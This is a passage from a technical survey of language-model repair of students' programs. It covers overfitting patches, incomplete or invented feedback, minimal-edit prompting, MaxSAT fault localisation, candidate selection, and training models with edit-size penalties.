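How common these patches are depends heavily on the tests. The lowest estimate is 1.85%, the share of PDB's sampled passing repairs that LeetCode's judge rejected. It is based on only four rejections, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 4.7%. The sample left out repairs identical to the reference solution, so the rate among all passing repairs should be lower. Experienced programmers found no wrong repairs in a separate sample of 100 that passed.

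The benchmark's developers compare this with a false-pass rate of 6.5% for programs that models wrote from scratch for LiveCodeBench. They suggest that repair is safer because the model starts from a nearly correct program, so weak tests only have to check the model's few changes. That advantage disappears if the model rewrites the program, or if the program wasn't nearly correct to begin with, as is true of many beginners' programs.

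*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) studied models repairing Java code that had stopped working after an update. Of the failed repairs, 23.7% were patches that passed every test but were wrong. This does not contradict the 1.85%, which is a share of passing repairs. In one case, the right fix changed one line in each of two places. The model got one of the changes right but deleted an entire `if` block that the right fix keeps.

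*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) tested two models on bug reports from Python projects. Showing the models the failing tests and letting them try again resolved some additional reports but also increased overfitting.

An overfitting fix is the hardest kind of under-correction for a student to notice. After a missed fault or a badly patched symptom, the next test run will often still fail, but repair B passes the course's tests, so the student moves on believing that 0 is a safe starting value. Only stronger tests or a careful reader would catch the mistake.

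### Results on students' programs

*Open, Small, Rigmarole* (Azaiz, Kiesler and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of incomplete feedback on students' work. It tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta that runs on an ordinary computer, on 55 Java programs from an introductory course at LMU Munich. In one exercise, students had to print the odd numbers from 1 to 10 and then "Boom!", and in the other they had to build a queue from a linked list. The prompt asked for all kinds of errors and hints for correcting them. The researchers ran it three times per program, producing 165 feedback texts.

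No text fixed every issue in a program. In 142 texts (86%), the model mixed correct advice with wrong advice, and in the other 23 all the corrections were wrong. It identified and located all the faults correctly in only 15 texts (9%). That figure slightly understates the model's performance, because 22 of the 55 programs had no faults. Among the 99 texts on faulty programs, the success rate was still at most about 15%.

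The model also missed real faults and reported false ones. It rarely flagged a Java error such as `if (size = 0)`, which assigns a value instead of comparing two. But it flagged loops that ran while `x < 10` rather than `x <= 10`, although both conditions print the same odd numbers. Azaiz and colleagues advise teachers and beginners against using it for feedback.

Larger models do much better. *Feedback-Generation for Programming Exercises With GPT-4* (Azaiz, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on the same 55 programs and found clear improvements over GPT-3.5, though the feedback sometimes contained both a statement that the program was correct and a request to fix an error.

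Zhang and colleagues recorded how models failed on students' OCaml programs. The three best models, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, fully repaired about 70% of the logic errors. Between 1% and 7% of their answers failed to locate or repair the error, and 10% to 21% could not be graded, including some that returned the student's code unchanged. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, the weakest model on this task, failed to locate or repair the error in 39% of its answers. Each program contained only one error, so the study did not measure how often a strong model fixes one error but misses a second.

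Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez come closer to this question with the Barcelona exam answers they studied, many of which had several faults. For each failing answer, they checked whether GPT-4 Turbo's feedback named at least one real fault and whether it named any that did not exist. The last column of the table combines two of the shares they published.

| Exam question | Feedback named a real fault | Feedback named an invented fault |
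|---|---|---|
| Rotated palindromes | 88% | 32% |
| Run-length encoding | 88% | 20% |
| Counting ones in a sorted list | 68% | 38% |
| Rearranging a list in place | 96% | 33% |
| Pairs that add up to a value | 91% | 42% |

Almost all of GPT-4 Turbo's corrected programs passed the tests, so a correct repair does not guarantee a correct explanation. The researchers checked this link directly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On four of the five questions, its feedback was less likely to name a real fault when its corrected program passed than when it failed, though the comparison is rough because few of its corrections failed.

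Newer models would probably do better, but studies on student submissions lag behind new model releases. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, students in a web development course rated 31 of GPT-4o's messages as poor. In seven of these, the model found no issue although the tests were failing, and in four it named a wrong issue and missed the real one. Students rated very few messages, so these counts only confirm that both failures reach students.

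### Whether incomplete feedback is good enough

Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez argue that each round of feedback needs to name only some of the faults. In their experience, a student usually works with a teacher and revises the program several times, getting closer to a solution each time. They argue that invented faults are a much more serious problem, because a beginner can't reliably recognise them.

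When feedback misses a fault, the student's next test run normally fails, and the student can ask again. An invented fault may lead the student to change working code and go on believing the false explanation even after the program passes.

On this view, a system can under-correct on purpose by finding and testing a complete repair, listing the faults, and then showing only one of them. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez propose a tool of this kind. For the two-fault `largest`, it might first ask the student when the function returns, and mention the starting value only after the student has moved the last line. A model that detected only the indentation fault could give the same first hint, but it couldn't follow up with one about the starting value.

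Two classroom studies suggest that mentioning one issue at a time can work. Heickal and Lan told GPT-4o mini to focus on one important issue in each hint. Students who received these hints had about 2.3 times the odds of eventually solving the problem as students who saw only test results. The hints may not have caused the difference, because students received them only after a failed submission.

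In the web development course, GPT-4o's feedback on a single issue cut the time to a solution by about 19%, compared with about 11% for feedback that explained up to three issues and how to fix them. But it reduced the number of attempts by only 9%, compared with 16%. Students who learn about one fault at a time have to submit more often. Among students with less than three years' experience, single-issue feedback barely reduced attempts.

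One objection to the argument comes from Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez's own small test with students. Up to 11 students read GPT-4 Turbo's feedback on four programs and decided whether it was right. If they thought it was, they rated its usefulness from 1 to 5.

| Program | Feedback | Students who thought it was right | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, with one simple fault | Named the fault | 11 of 11 | 4.4 |
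| Faulty | Named some of the faults | 5 of 10 | 3.0 |
| Faulty | Named only faults that did not exist | 3 of 9 | 4.0 |
| Correct | Named faults that did not exist | 6 of 10 | 3.7 |

The last row supports their worry about invented faults, since most students believed them. But half the students rejected true feedback because they did not recognise it as true, and those who accepted it found it less useful than others found the false feedback. Each row covers only one program, so the results could reflect the programs as much as the feedback. Still, incomplete feedback seems to do more harm than the argument allows.

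The argument also depends on the student getting another round of feedback and on tests that expose the remaining fault. Exams and submission limits may prevent another round. If the course's tests contain no all-negative list, a student who gets repair B never learns that anything is missing.

Feedback that mentions only the indentation leaves open whether the starting value is correct, but presenting the re-indented program as the "corrected version" falsely assures the student that the value is right. The argument therefore doesn't excuse a missed fault when a system shows a complete program.

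### How pressure for small edits leaves faults in place

The easiest way to make an edit smaller is to fix less. Suppose a system ranks candidate repairs by how many tests they pass, minus a penalty for size:

```text
score = share of tests passed − λ × edit cost
```

Edit cost is again the share of lines changed, and λ sets how strongly the system prefers small edits. For the two-fault `largest` and the three lists in the table above, the candidates score as follows:

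| Candidate | Tests passed | Edit cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting value only | 2/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 − λ/6 |
| Both faults | 1 | 2/6 | 1 − λ/3 |

If λ is below 2, the system chooses the complete repair. Between 2 and 4, it leaves the indentation fault in place, and above 4 it changes nothing. Requiring a repair to pass every test before its size counts, as Ke and colleagues do, prevents this under-correction. It does not prevent overfitting, as repair B shows.

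A request to keep the student's code could also lead to under-correction if the student's approach cannot work. In the coin exercise, where always taking the largest coin fails for the amount 6, a model asked to make a small change might add a special case for 6 instead of replacing the approach. Training can cause the same problem, for example when a model trained on small repairs stops fixing unfamiliar kinds of bugs.

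So far, though, instructions to make small edits have not led to under-correction on benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues' request to preserve the code raised the pass rate slightly. In PDB, models had higher recall when the prompt asked for minimal edits than when it asked them to debug freely, though part of that difference may come from rewrites that the scoring software failed to match. The two most precise models on PDB-Single, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also had the highest recall. But the complete repairs in both benchmarks were short, so a model could fix the whole fault with small edits, which was not possible on the coin exercise.

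## Limiting an edit when the model is used: instructions, marked lines and choice among candidates

Few courses train their own models, and most send students' programs to an existing one, so they have to keep edits small without changing the model itself. A course can change the wording of the request, restrict which lines the model may edit, or collect several repairs and choose among them. Changing the wording is the easiest option but also the least reliable, because the model may not follow the instructions.

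### Asking the model to keep the student's code

Zhu and colleagues tested a preservation instruction by adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to their usual request, which ended with "Fix and complete my function". The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

This reduced the average excess token distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and cut the added cognitive complexity by 26.6%. The average pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points to 83.7% (95% confidence interval for the gain 1.5 to 3.1), with gains in 40 of the 50 settings. The table shows the same seven models as before, with reasoning turned on.

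| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, with the instruction | Passed, plain request | Passed, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 86.3% | 87.8% |
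| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 91.2% | 93.0% |

OpenAI's models over-edited most and improved most with the instruction. Even so, GPT-5.5 with the instruction unnecessarily changed about twice as much code as Claude Opus 4.7 did without it. Instructors who can choose their model may gain more from that choice than from the wording of the prompt.

Zhu and colleagues think the pass rate rose because the instruction leads a model to treat the existing code as evidence of what the program should do. A simpler possible explanation is that a model rewriting fewer lines has fewer chances to break a working one.

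They also tried other wordings on one smaller model, Qwen3-14B.

| Instruction | Passed | Excess token distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

With 400 problems, the differences in pass rate could be due to chance, but the differences in edit size are large. The three-line limit gave the smallest edits, with about a fifth of the excess seen without any instruction. It had almost no effect on the pass rate here because no known repair in this benchmark touches more than two lines. A course could not rely on repairs being that short. A student who forgot an `if` around ten lines of working code needs eleven line edits, and a model that kept to the limit would have to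 leave the fault in place or hide it with a workaround.

The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* used a blunter prompt, which included "ONLY fix the bugs. Make minimal edits." It also told the model not to write a new solution, reformat correct lines or touch the comments. Every model lost precision without these limits, most clearly Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost 40 percentage points. It is one of the two most precise models on PDB-Single, so most of its advantage came from following the instruction. The paper concludes that such instructions are necessary but not sufficient, because models such as GPT-5.1-Codex still rewrite heavily when given them.

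### Letting the model try again

Repeating the instruction to make minimal edits does not keep edits small when a model revises a failed repair. In PDB's test of up to three revisions, the prompt included this instruction in every round, but precision did not improve.

Models that saw the tests and error messages were often less precise than models that saw only their own failed answers, although they had more information about the fault. The developers think models treat a failed test as a sign of a general problem and so rewrite more of the program.

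A course that lets a model retry should compare each new attempt with the student's submission. Comparing it with the previous attempt would hide how far the code has drifted from the student's, because a series of small revisions can add up to a rewrite.

### Finding the faulty lines before asking for a repair

An instruction to edit less does not tell the model where to edit. Orvalho, Janota and Manquinho (2025), in *Counterexample Guided Program Repair Using Zero-Shot Learning and MaxSAT-based Fault Localization*, divide the work. A logic solver finds the faulty lines, and a language model writes their replacements. The method has four steps:

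1. A tool called CFaults translates the program and all the tests it fails into one large logical formula. The formula insists on the right outputs but lets the solver switch off statements, so that a switched-off statement may have any effect. The solver then keeps as many statements switched on as it can. This is a maximum satisfiability problem, or MaxSAT. The statements that it has to switch off are the suspected fault.
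2. The system marks these lines in the prompt. It either adds a `FIXME` comment to each one or removes the line and leaves a numbered hole.
3. The model receives the marked program with the exercise text and the tests, and returns a complete program.
4. The system runs the tests. If one fails, it sends the model that test as a counterexample and asks again, until a program passes or 90 seconds have gone by.

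If the solver blames the second line of `largest`, a Python version of the prompt with holes would contain this:

```python
def largest(nums):
    @ HOLE 1 @
    for i in range(1, len(nums)):
        if nums[i] > best:
            best = nums[i]
    return best
```

The paper gives a similar example, a student's C program that should print the largest of three numbers but has two wrong conditions. IBM's Granite and Google's CodeGemma, two small coding models, could not repair it within 90 seconds, even with repeated attempts. With holes in place of the two conditions, both models repaired it on the first attempt.

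#### Results on 1,431 student programs

Orvalho and colleagues tested the method on 1,431 faulty programs from an introductory C course, all of which compiled but failed at least one test. The six models were small enough (about 4 to 8 billion parameters) to run on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory, which suits courses that do not want to send students' work to an outside company. The table shows the share of programs that each model repaired when given the exercise text and the tests, but no counterexample or reference solution.

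| Model | Plain request | `FIXME` marks | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 43.7% | 39.6% | 48.3% |
| CodeGemma | 41.7% | 41.4% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3 | 39.4% | 37.4% | 40.4% |
| Gemma | 34.7% | 31.2% | 37.2% |
| Phi-3 | 34.5% | 32.1% | 38.2% |
| CodeLlama | 34.4% | 33.6% | 40.0% |

Holes helped every model, by between 1 and 6 points. With `FIXME` marks, every model did slightly worse than with the plain request, which already asked for as few changes as possible. The marks helped only when the models also saw a reference solution, and then most but not all of them, although Orvalho and colleagues write that even the marks helped. Holes may have worked better because they remove the student's mistake, which a marked line still shows to the model.

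Clara repaired 34.6% of the same programs, and Verifix, a tool that aligns the student's program with the teacher's solution, repaired 6%. Both tools need the student's program to have the same control flow as a correct one. Clara rejected more than half of the programs for this reason, and Granite with holes repaired 37% of those. But in the quarter of programs with the most branches and loops, no model repaired more than about 17%.

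Sending failed tests back to the model as counterexamples made little difference. It changed the number of repaired programs by between −12 and +26 out of 1,431, both with plain requests and with holes. In 89% of successful cases, the model's first answer had already passed.

#### Whether the patches were smaller

Orvalho and colleagues also report that holes led to smaller fixes. Their measure compares two syntax-tree distances, from the student's program to the repair and from the student's program to the teacher's reference solution:

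```text
score = max(0, 1 − distance(student, repair) / distance(student, reference))
```

A score near 1 means that the model changed very little, and 0 means that the repair is at least as far from the student's program as the reference solution is. The published figures are sums over all repaired programs, so a model that repairs more programs gets a higher total even if its patches are no smaller. Dividing each total by the number of repairs gives the average score:

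| Model | Plain request | Holes |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Granite | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| CodeGemma | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Gemma | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Phi-3 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The averages rose slightly for three models and fell for the other three. The comparison is not exact, because the extra programs that a model repairs only with holes may need larger changes. Still, the experiment gives good evidence that holes lead to more repairs but little evidence that they make the repairs smaller.

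#### Showing the model a reference solution

Many courses have a reference solution, but a model that sees it may copy it instead of fixing the student's program. Given holes and counterexamples, Granite repaired 876 programs when it saw the reference solution and 681 when it did not. But 442 of the 876 repairs had exactly the same syntax tree as the reference solution, despite an instruction not to copy it. The other 434 were fewer than the model produced without any help, and the average score fell from 0.78 to 0.38.

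A student whose `largest` was replaced by the teacher's version would be in the same position as one who received repair C, with a program that passes the tests but is no longer their own.

### When more than one line could be at fault

A fault can lie in a combination of lines, although programmers often speak of "the faulty line". In `largest`, it lies in the combination of line 2 (`best = 0`), which repair A changes, and line 3, the loop header, which also looks wrong.

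A solver that switches off one line at a time faces this ambiguity. The next table shows whether the program could give the right answer on each list if one line could do anything.

| Line switched off | [9, 4, 7] | [-5, -2, -9] |
|---|---|---|
| 2, `best = 0` | yes | yes |
| 3, the loop header | yes | no |
| 4, the `if` condition | no | yes |
| 5, `best = nums[i]` | yes | no |
| 6, `return best` | yes | yes |

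If the tests contain only [9, 4, 7], the solver finds four lines equally likely to be at fault. A hole in line 3 could then lead the model to write repair B. Adding the all-negative list rules out lines 3 and 5 but not line 6, because returning the right answer always fixes a program. A model asked to fill a hole in line 6 would probably write `return max(nums)`, and the student's loop would no longer affect the result.

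More tests cannot distinguish line 2 from line 6, so the system needs another rule. It could choose the earliest suspect line, or ask the model for a repair at each one and compare the results. A teacher could also exclude the `return` line, though the fault is occasionally there.

The solver identifies suspected faults from the program's behaviour. Letting the model find the fault by itself takes less computation but helped less in a recent test. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learner-Tailored Program Repair*, asked models to mark the faulty lines of 407 difficult programs and then use those marks to repair them. GPT-4o repaired 19.4%, compared with 18.4% without the marking step, and Claude 4 repaired 18.4%, compared with 18.2%. Telling Qwen3-14B to find the bug first did make its edits smaller on Zhu and colleagues' one-token faults, but those faults are much easier to find.

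### Output that can only change the chosen lines

Orvalho and colleagues' models still return the whole program, so they can rewrite the loop while filling the hole. A stricter system has the model return only the replacement text and then inserts it into the program, so every other line stays exactly as the student wrote it. The model also doesn't have to state line numbers, because the system already has the location.

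MMAPR, the Codex-based system of Zhang and colleagues, does this for syntax errors. It starts from the line where the Python parser reports an error, then adds the neighbouring lines with at least the same indentation and the `if`, `for` or other control-flow line that contains them. MMAPR gives Codex only this chunk and replaces those lines with Codex's answer. If the program still doesn't parse, MMAPR repeats the process once.

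Working on chunks reduced the average edit at this stage from 9.4 tokens to 5.5. The reduction was largest on the exercises with the largest edits. On one exercise the average fell from 42.6 tokens to 17.4, but it hardly changed on exercises that needed edits of only two or three tokens. Even with this restriction, MMAPR fixed the syntax of all 286 student programs in its test.

Syntax errors are easier to fix because the parser reports roughly where they are. For a logic error, a strict format limits the repair to the lines the system has marked, so the repair can only be as good as that choice of lines. Suppose the system lets the model replace only line 3 of `largest`, the loop header. As long as line 2 sets `best` to 0, no ordinary loop header makes the program correct for all-negative lists. If the tests include such a list, every answer fails and the student gets no feedback. If they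 don't, the student gets repair B. A model that returns the whole program can still change line 2, even when the system has marked the wrong line.

A system could start with the strict format, asking for the suspected line alone, and ask for the whole function only if no answer passes. Students with a small fault in an obvious place would get a repair that cannot change any other line, and the others could still get a repair.

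### Sampling several repairs and choosing the nearest

A model can give different answers to the same request, so a system can ask several times, discard the repairs that fail a test, and return the one closest to the student's program. MMAPR does this for logic errors, sending Codex several prompts with different combinations of the exercise text, the tests and the faulty code, and collecting up to ten candidates from each. PyFiXV, a system by Phung and colleagues for explaining syntax errors, chooses its repair in a similar way before a separate stage checks the explanation.

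The fix_p@k score shows how much this choice helps. For a model with 3 good repairs in 10, drawing five instead of one raised the score from 0.3 to 0.92. A system can reach 0.92 by returning the passing repair nearest to the student's program, because if any passing repair among the five is small enough, the nearest one is too. The gain depends on the model's answers differing, so a model that over-edits in the same way every time would not benefit.

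More candidates also raise the number of programs repaired. In Orvalho and colleagues' experiment, Granite repaired 48.3% of the programs with its best single prompt and 59.1% with at least one of the six prompts that did not show a reference solution. For 70.8% of the programs, at least one of the six models produced a repair.

It is less clear how much smaller MMAPR's choice makes the patches, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with taking the first repair that passed. The average patch varied widely by exercise, from about 6 tokens on the easiest to 131 on the hardest. Choosing among candidates yields a small repair only if the model wrote one, and on the hardest exercise even the nearest passing repair was a substantial rewrite.

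The method also has a serious weakness when the tests cover too few cases, because it selects repair B over repair A whenever both pass. Each additional candidate raises the chance that a small but wrong repair will pass the tests. A course that adds this step should therefore strengthen its tests first. It can also run the candidates that pass on new inputs and check whether their outputs differ, as those of A and B would on an all-negative list.

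### Undoing changes that the tests do not need

A system can also make a single repair smaller by undoing the model's changes one at a time, rerunning the tests after each, and leaving a change out if the program still passes. Once it has tried them all, every remaining change is needed to pass the tests.

Suppose a model returns this repair of `largest`, which is correct but does more than it needs to:

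```diff
 def largest(nums):
+    if not nums:
+        return None
-    best = 0
+    best = nums[0]
-    for i in range(1, len(nums)):
+    for i in range(0, len(nums)):
         if nums[i] > best:
             best = nums[i]
     return best
```

If the tests are [9, 4, 7] and [-5, -2, -9], the system removes the empty-list check and the program still passes. When it restores `best = 0`, the second test fails, so it puts `best = nums[0]` back. It then restores the old loop header and the program passes, which leaves repair A.

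If [9, 4, 7] is the only test, the same procedure turns a correct program into a wrong one. Restoring `best = 0` no longer causes a failure, because the loop now starts at position 0 and finds the 9. The system therefore keeps the old starting value, which forces it to keep the new loop header, and the result is repair B. If it had tried restoring the loop header first, it would have reached repair A. When the tests cover too little, the order of the steps can determine whether the student's program ends up correct.

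Rewrites such as repair C are hard to shrink with this procedure, because undoing any one of C's five line edits breaks the program. Undoing the first four together works and leaves the student's loop followed by `return max(nums)`. This repair is much smaller than C by every measure, but it is arguably a worse lesson, since the student now has a loop that does nothing.

Sarfgen and PDB's scoring software use related searches. But PDB's software shortens a model's edit only to calculate precision, and it relies on known repairs for the program's other faults, which a course doesn't have.

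Undoing changes should work best against the most common form of over-editing in PDB's sample, edits to lines that were already correct. To undo a renamed variable, the system has to restore every occurrence at once. The procedure might also correct some failed repairs in which a model fixed every original fault but introduced a new one. If the new fault is in an edit that nothing else depends on, undoing that edit would leave a working program.

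### Fixes by other students

A system can show a model how other students repaired similar programs instead of limiting what the model may change. MMAPR keeps pairs of programs from the same student, one faulty and one correct. For a new submission, it looks for faulty programs that pass and fail the same tests as the submission and adds the three most similar pairs to the prompt. These examples raised the share of programs MMAPR repaired from 86.7% to 96.5% without making the average patch larger.

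However, two students can fail the same tests for different reasons, especially if their approaches differ. Dai and colleagues' system, LSGen, therefore searches for similar edits. A separate model turns each program into a list of numbers that reflects its content. LSGen subtracts the numbers for another student's faulty program from those for that student's corrected one, and the difference roughly describes the change. It then adds this difference to the numbers for the new submission and checks whether the result is close to the numbers for the other student's corrected program. If it is, the two students probably made a similar mistake in similar code.

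The collection contains only modest corrections because LSGen keeps, for each student and exercise, the correct version that preserved the most of a faulty one, and only if at least 65% of the correct version's lines were already in the faulty one. Repair A would qualify because five of its six lines are unchanged, but Repair C would not, since only one of its four lines is.

The prompt contains the five best matches as diffs, each with a written explanation of the fault. If the model's repair fails, LSGen searches again for corrections that suit the student's program but differ from the failed attempt. The table gives the share of the 407 programs that each method repaired.

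| Help given to the model | GPT-4o | Claude 4 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 18.2% | 6.4% |
| Pairs with matching test results (PyDex, a later version of MMAPR) | 37.1% | 38.8% | 17.2% |
| LSGen, one attempt | 80.6% | 81.3% | 46.2% |
| LSGen, up to three more attempts | 91.4% | 91.7% | 57.5% |

The starting figures are low partly because Dai and colleagues removed every program that GPT-4o had repaired more than once in three tries. Claude 4 played no part in the selection but did just as badly without help, which suggests that the programs really are hard. The last row has an advantage over the others because the extra attempts rely on the judge's verdict on each repair. The single attempt is a fairer comparison, and its gain is still more than 40 points for both large models.

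Both models did much better when the corrections were shown as diffs. When Dai and colleagues replaced the diffs and explanations with the full faulty and correct programs, and allowed one extra attempt, GPT-4o's rate fell from 88.0% to 77.4% and the small Qwen model's fell from 51.1% to 25.6%. A diff shows the model what to change. It also gives the model less to copy than a whole program does, which might avoid the problem Orvalho and colleagues had with the teacher's solution.

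LSGen's prompt asks for minimal changes, but Dai and colleagues did not report the size of the patches, so it is unknown whether the repairs stay small. A student might still receive a repair modelled on someone else's program. The method also needs many past submissions, which a large programming site has but a new course does not. LSGen drew on about 274,000 for 110 problems.

### Hints from a tutor

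A new course may have no past submissions, but it usually has a tutor who can read students' programs. CREF, the 2024 framework for programming tutors, involves the tutor in the repair. Its developers collected 1,239 faulty C++ programs, each with a tutor's guidance, a description of the solution, the failing tests and a corrected version. When they gave 12 language models different parts of this information, the tutor's guidance helped most.

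CREF supplies the information over a conversation in which the model can also see its earlier failed repairs. With GPT-4, an average of 76.6% of repairs were correct over five attempts at each program. Across models, the gain over the baseline was between 17.2% and 24.6%.

A tutor's hint can also point to the faulty line when the tests don't identify it. For `largest`, "your starting value is wrong when every number is negative" points to line 2, whereas a solver would rate line 6 as equally likely to be wrong. Writing a hint for each program takes some of the tutor time that automated feedback was meant to save, but less than writing a full correction. A course could reserve hints for submissions where the candidate repairs conflict or none is small.

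## Training models to make smaller edits

Training can make small edits a model's default, while instructions, marked lines and selection counteract its tendency to rewrite without changing it. Training requires access to the model's weights, so the published experiments use open models, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters. These are much weaker than the models most people now use for coding.

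### When the reward depends only on the tests

Ke and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to repair Python and Verilog programs, using the usual reward for passing tests. As more repairs passed, the share of lines changed rose above 0.6.

The table shows the 7B model's results on new programs, before and after training. A repair counts as small if it passes the tests and changes no more lines than the known repair (fix_1@1).

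| Training | Python, passed | Python, passed and small | Verilog, passed | Verilog, passed and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| None, but the prompt asks for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Reward for passing tests only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward for passing tests and editing little | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

After training on tests alone, nearly half of the passing Python repairs and almost all of the passing Verilog repairs were larger than the known repair. One of the Python programs should round halves away from zero but rounds them towards zero. The model trained on tests alone rewrote the whole function and made new mistakes with negative halves, while the model trained with a size penalty changed two lines, swapping the functions that round up and down.

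### A size penalty for correct repairs

Ke and colleagues' method, PRepair, first makes its own training data and then changes the reward:

1. The model receives a correct program and inserts a subtle fault. It does this 32 times for each of 2,869 Python problems from LeetCode.
2. The software keeps four faulty versions per problem, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, and drops any that still pass the tests. This leaves 10,242 faulty programs.
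3. The model writes eight repairs of each faulty program, and the software runs the tests on all eight.
4. If at least 80% of the eight are correct, the correct ones lose a small part of their reward, and the larger edits lose more.

The reward for one repair is

```text
penalty = σ( (edit cost − average edit cost) / standard deviation )

reward  = 1 − β × penalty   if the repair passes and enough of the group is correct
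          1                 if the repair passes and too few of the group are correct
          0                 if the repair fails
```

The average and standard deviation cover only the correct repairs in the group. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The best setting for β was 0.05, so the reward for a correct repair never drops by more than a twentieth.

Such a small penalty can have a large effect because the training algorithm rescales the rewards within each group. It subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, and the result determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from each answer. Suppose the model writes eight repairs of `largest`, of which most are repair A and one is repair C. Repair A earns about 0.98 and repair C about 0.95. The table shows these rewards after rescaling.

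| The group of eight | Repair A | Repair C | Failed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six A, one C, one failure | 0.39 | 0.31 | −2.64 |
| Seven A, one C | 0.38 | −2.65 | none |

While some of the eight repairs still fail, training mainly pushes the model away from failure, and C counts as almost as good as A. Once all eight are correct, they differ only in size, and training pushes the model away from C as strongly as it would from a failure.

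This may also explain why the 80% threshold mattered less than Ke and colleagues suggest. Without any threshold, the pass rate was 90.7% instead of 91.2%, and the share of small correct repairs was unchanged at about 82%. Raising the penalty to β = 0.25 while keeping the 80% threshold did more harm, lowering the pass rate to 88.8% and the share of small correct repairs to 77.9%.

The benefits of the size penalty also carried over to another language. When Ke and colleagues trained models on Python and tested them on Verilog, the pass rate of the model rewarded only for passing tests fell from 57.1% to 48.8%, and its share of small repairs fell from 36.4% to 10.9%. The model trained with the size penalty kept a stable pass rate and made more small repairs. Small edits are also faster to produce because the software can reuse unchanged text from the student's program as a draft. Training with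 the penalty raised the model's output speed by up to 15%, while training on tests alone lowered it by up to 35%.

A course that already samples several repairs and picks the one closest to the student's program would still gain from this training. A single repair from the trained 7B model was both small and correct 81.6% of the time, while ten repairs from the untrained model included a small, correct one 74.2% of the time. But training also makes a model's answers more alike, which reduces the benefit of sampling. Before training, the 3B model repaired 53.8% of the Python programs in one attempt and 86.5% in ten. After training with the penalty, it repaired 79.1% in one attempt but only 81.1% in ten.

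### Faults of a kind the model has not seen

Students make mistakes that no training set contains, so a trained model also has to make small edits when it fixes unfamiliar faults. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, another small open model. They inserted between one and ten faults into each of 4,141 programs, using the same fixed list of small changes as in their benchmark. For testing, they also prepared 20 other types of fault, such as swapping `min` with `max`, or `break` with `continue`.

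They compared four ways of training:

- Supervised tuning shows the model each faulty program with its known repair and trains it to reproduce the repair.
- Supervised tuning on the model's own repairs lets the model write eight repairs per program, and then trains it on the three correct ones closest to the known repair.
- Preference tuning takes two of the model's correct repairs, one with a small edit and one with a large edit, and makes the small one more likely relative to the other.
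- Reinforcement learning has the model write 16 repairs at a time and rewards each for passing the tests and for its small size.

The last column of the table shows how well each model writes programs from scratch on LiveCodeBench, where the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training | Passed, familiar fault types | Passed, new fault types | Excess token distance, new types | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
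| Supervised tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised tuning on the model's own repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference tuning | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised tuning repaired almost all programs with familiar types of bug but fewer than half of those with new types. Its ideal-looking excess distance (how much more the model changed than the known repair did) covers only the repairs that passed. The model had learned to undo a particular list of changes, and it lost nearly half of its general coding ability during training. Reinforcement learning was the only method that kept this ability, and its edits on new types were about half as large as those from preference tuning.

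Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with exactly one fault in every program. The untrained model's repairs passed the tests 74.5% of the time, with an excess of 0.089. Reinforcement learning cut the excess to 0.024 and left the pass rate almost unchanged at 75.3%. Preference tuning cut the excess further, to 0.013, but the pass rate fell to 64.0%. This may be because both repairs in each preference pair were correct, so the training never favored a correct repair over an incorrect one.

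#### The reward, tried on `largest`

Zhu and colleagues' reward for a repair that passes is 0.1 minus its excess distance, and a repair that fails gets −0.2. If the tests include an all-negative list, the three repairs of `largest` score as follows:

| Repair | Passes | Excess token distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | no | not used | −0.20 |
| C | yes | 0.82 | −0.72 |

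A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 earns less than a failed one, so the model learns that a complete rewrite is worse than no repair. Researchers who want small edits may accept that, but a student is arguably better off with a rewritten program that works than with no working program. Without the all-negative list, B passes and earns 0.15, more than A, because B changes fewer tokens than the known repair.

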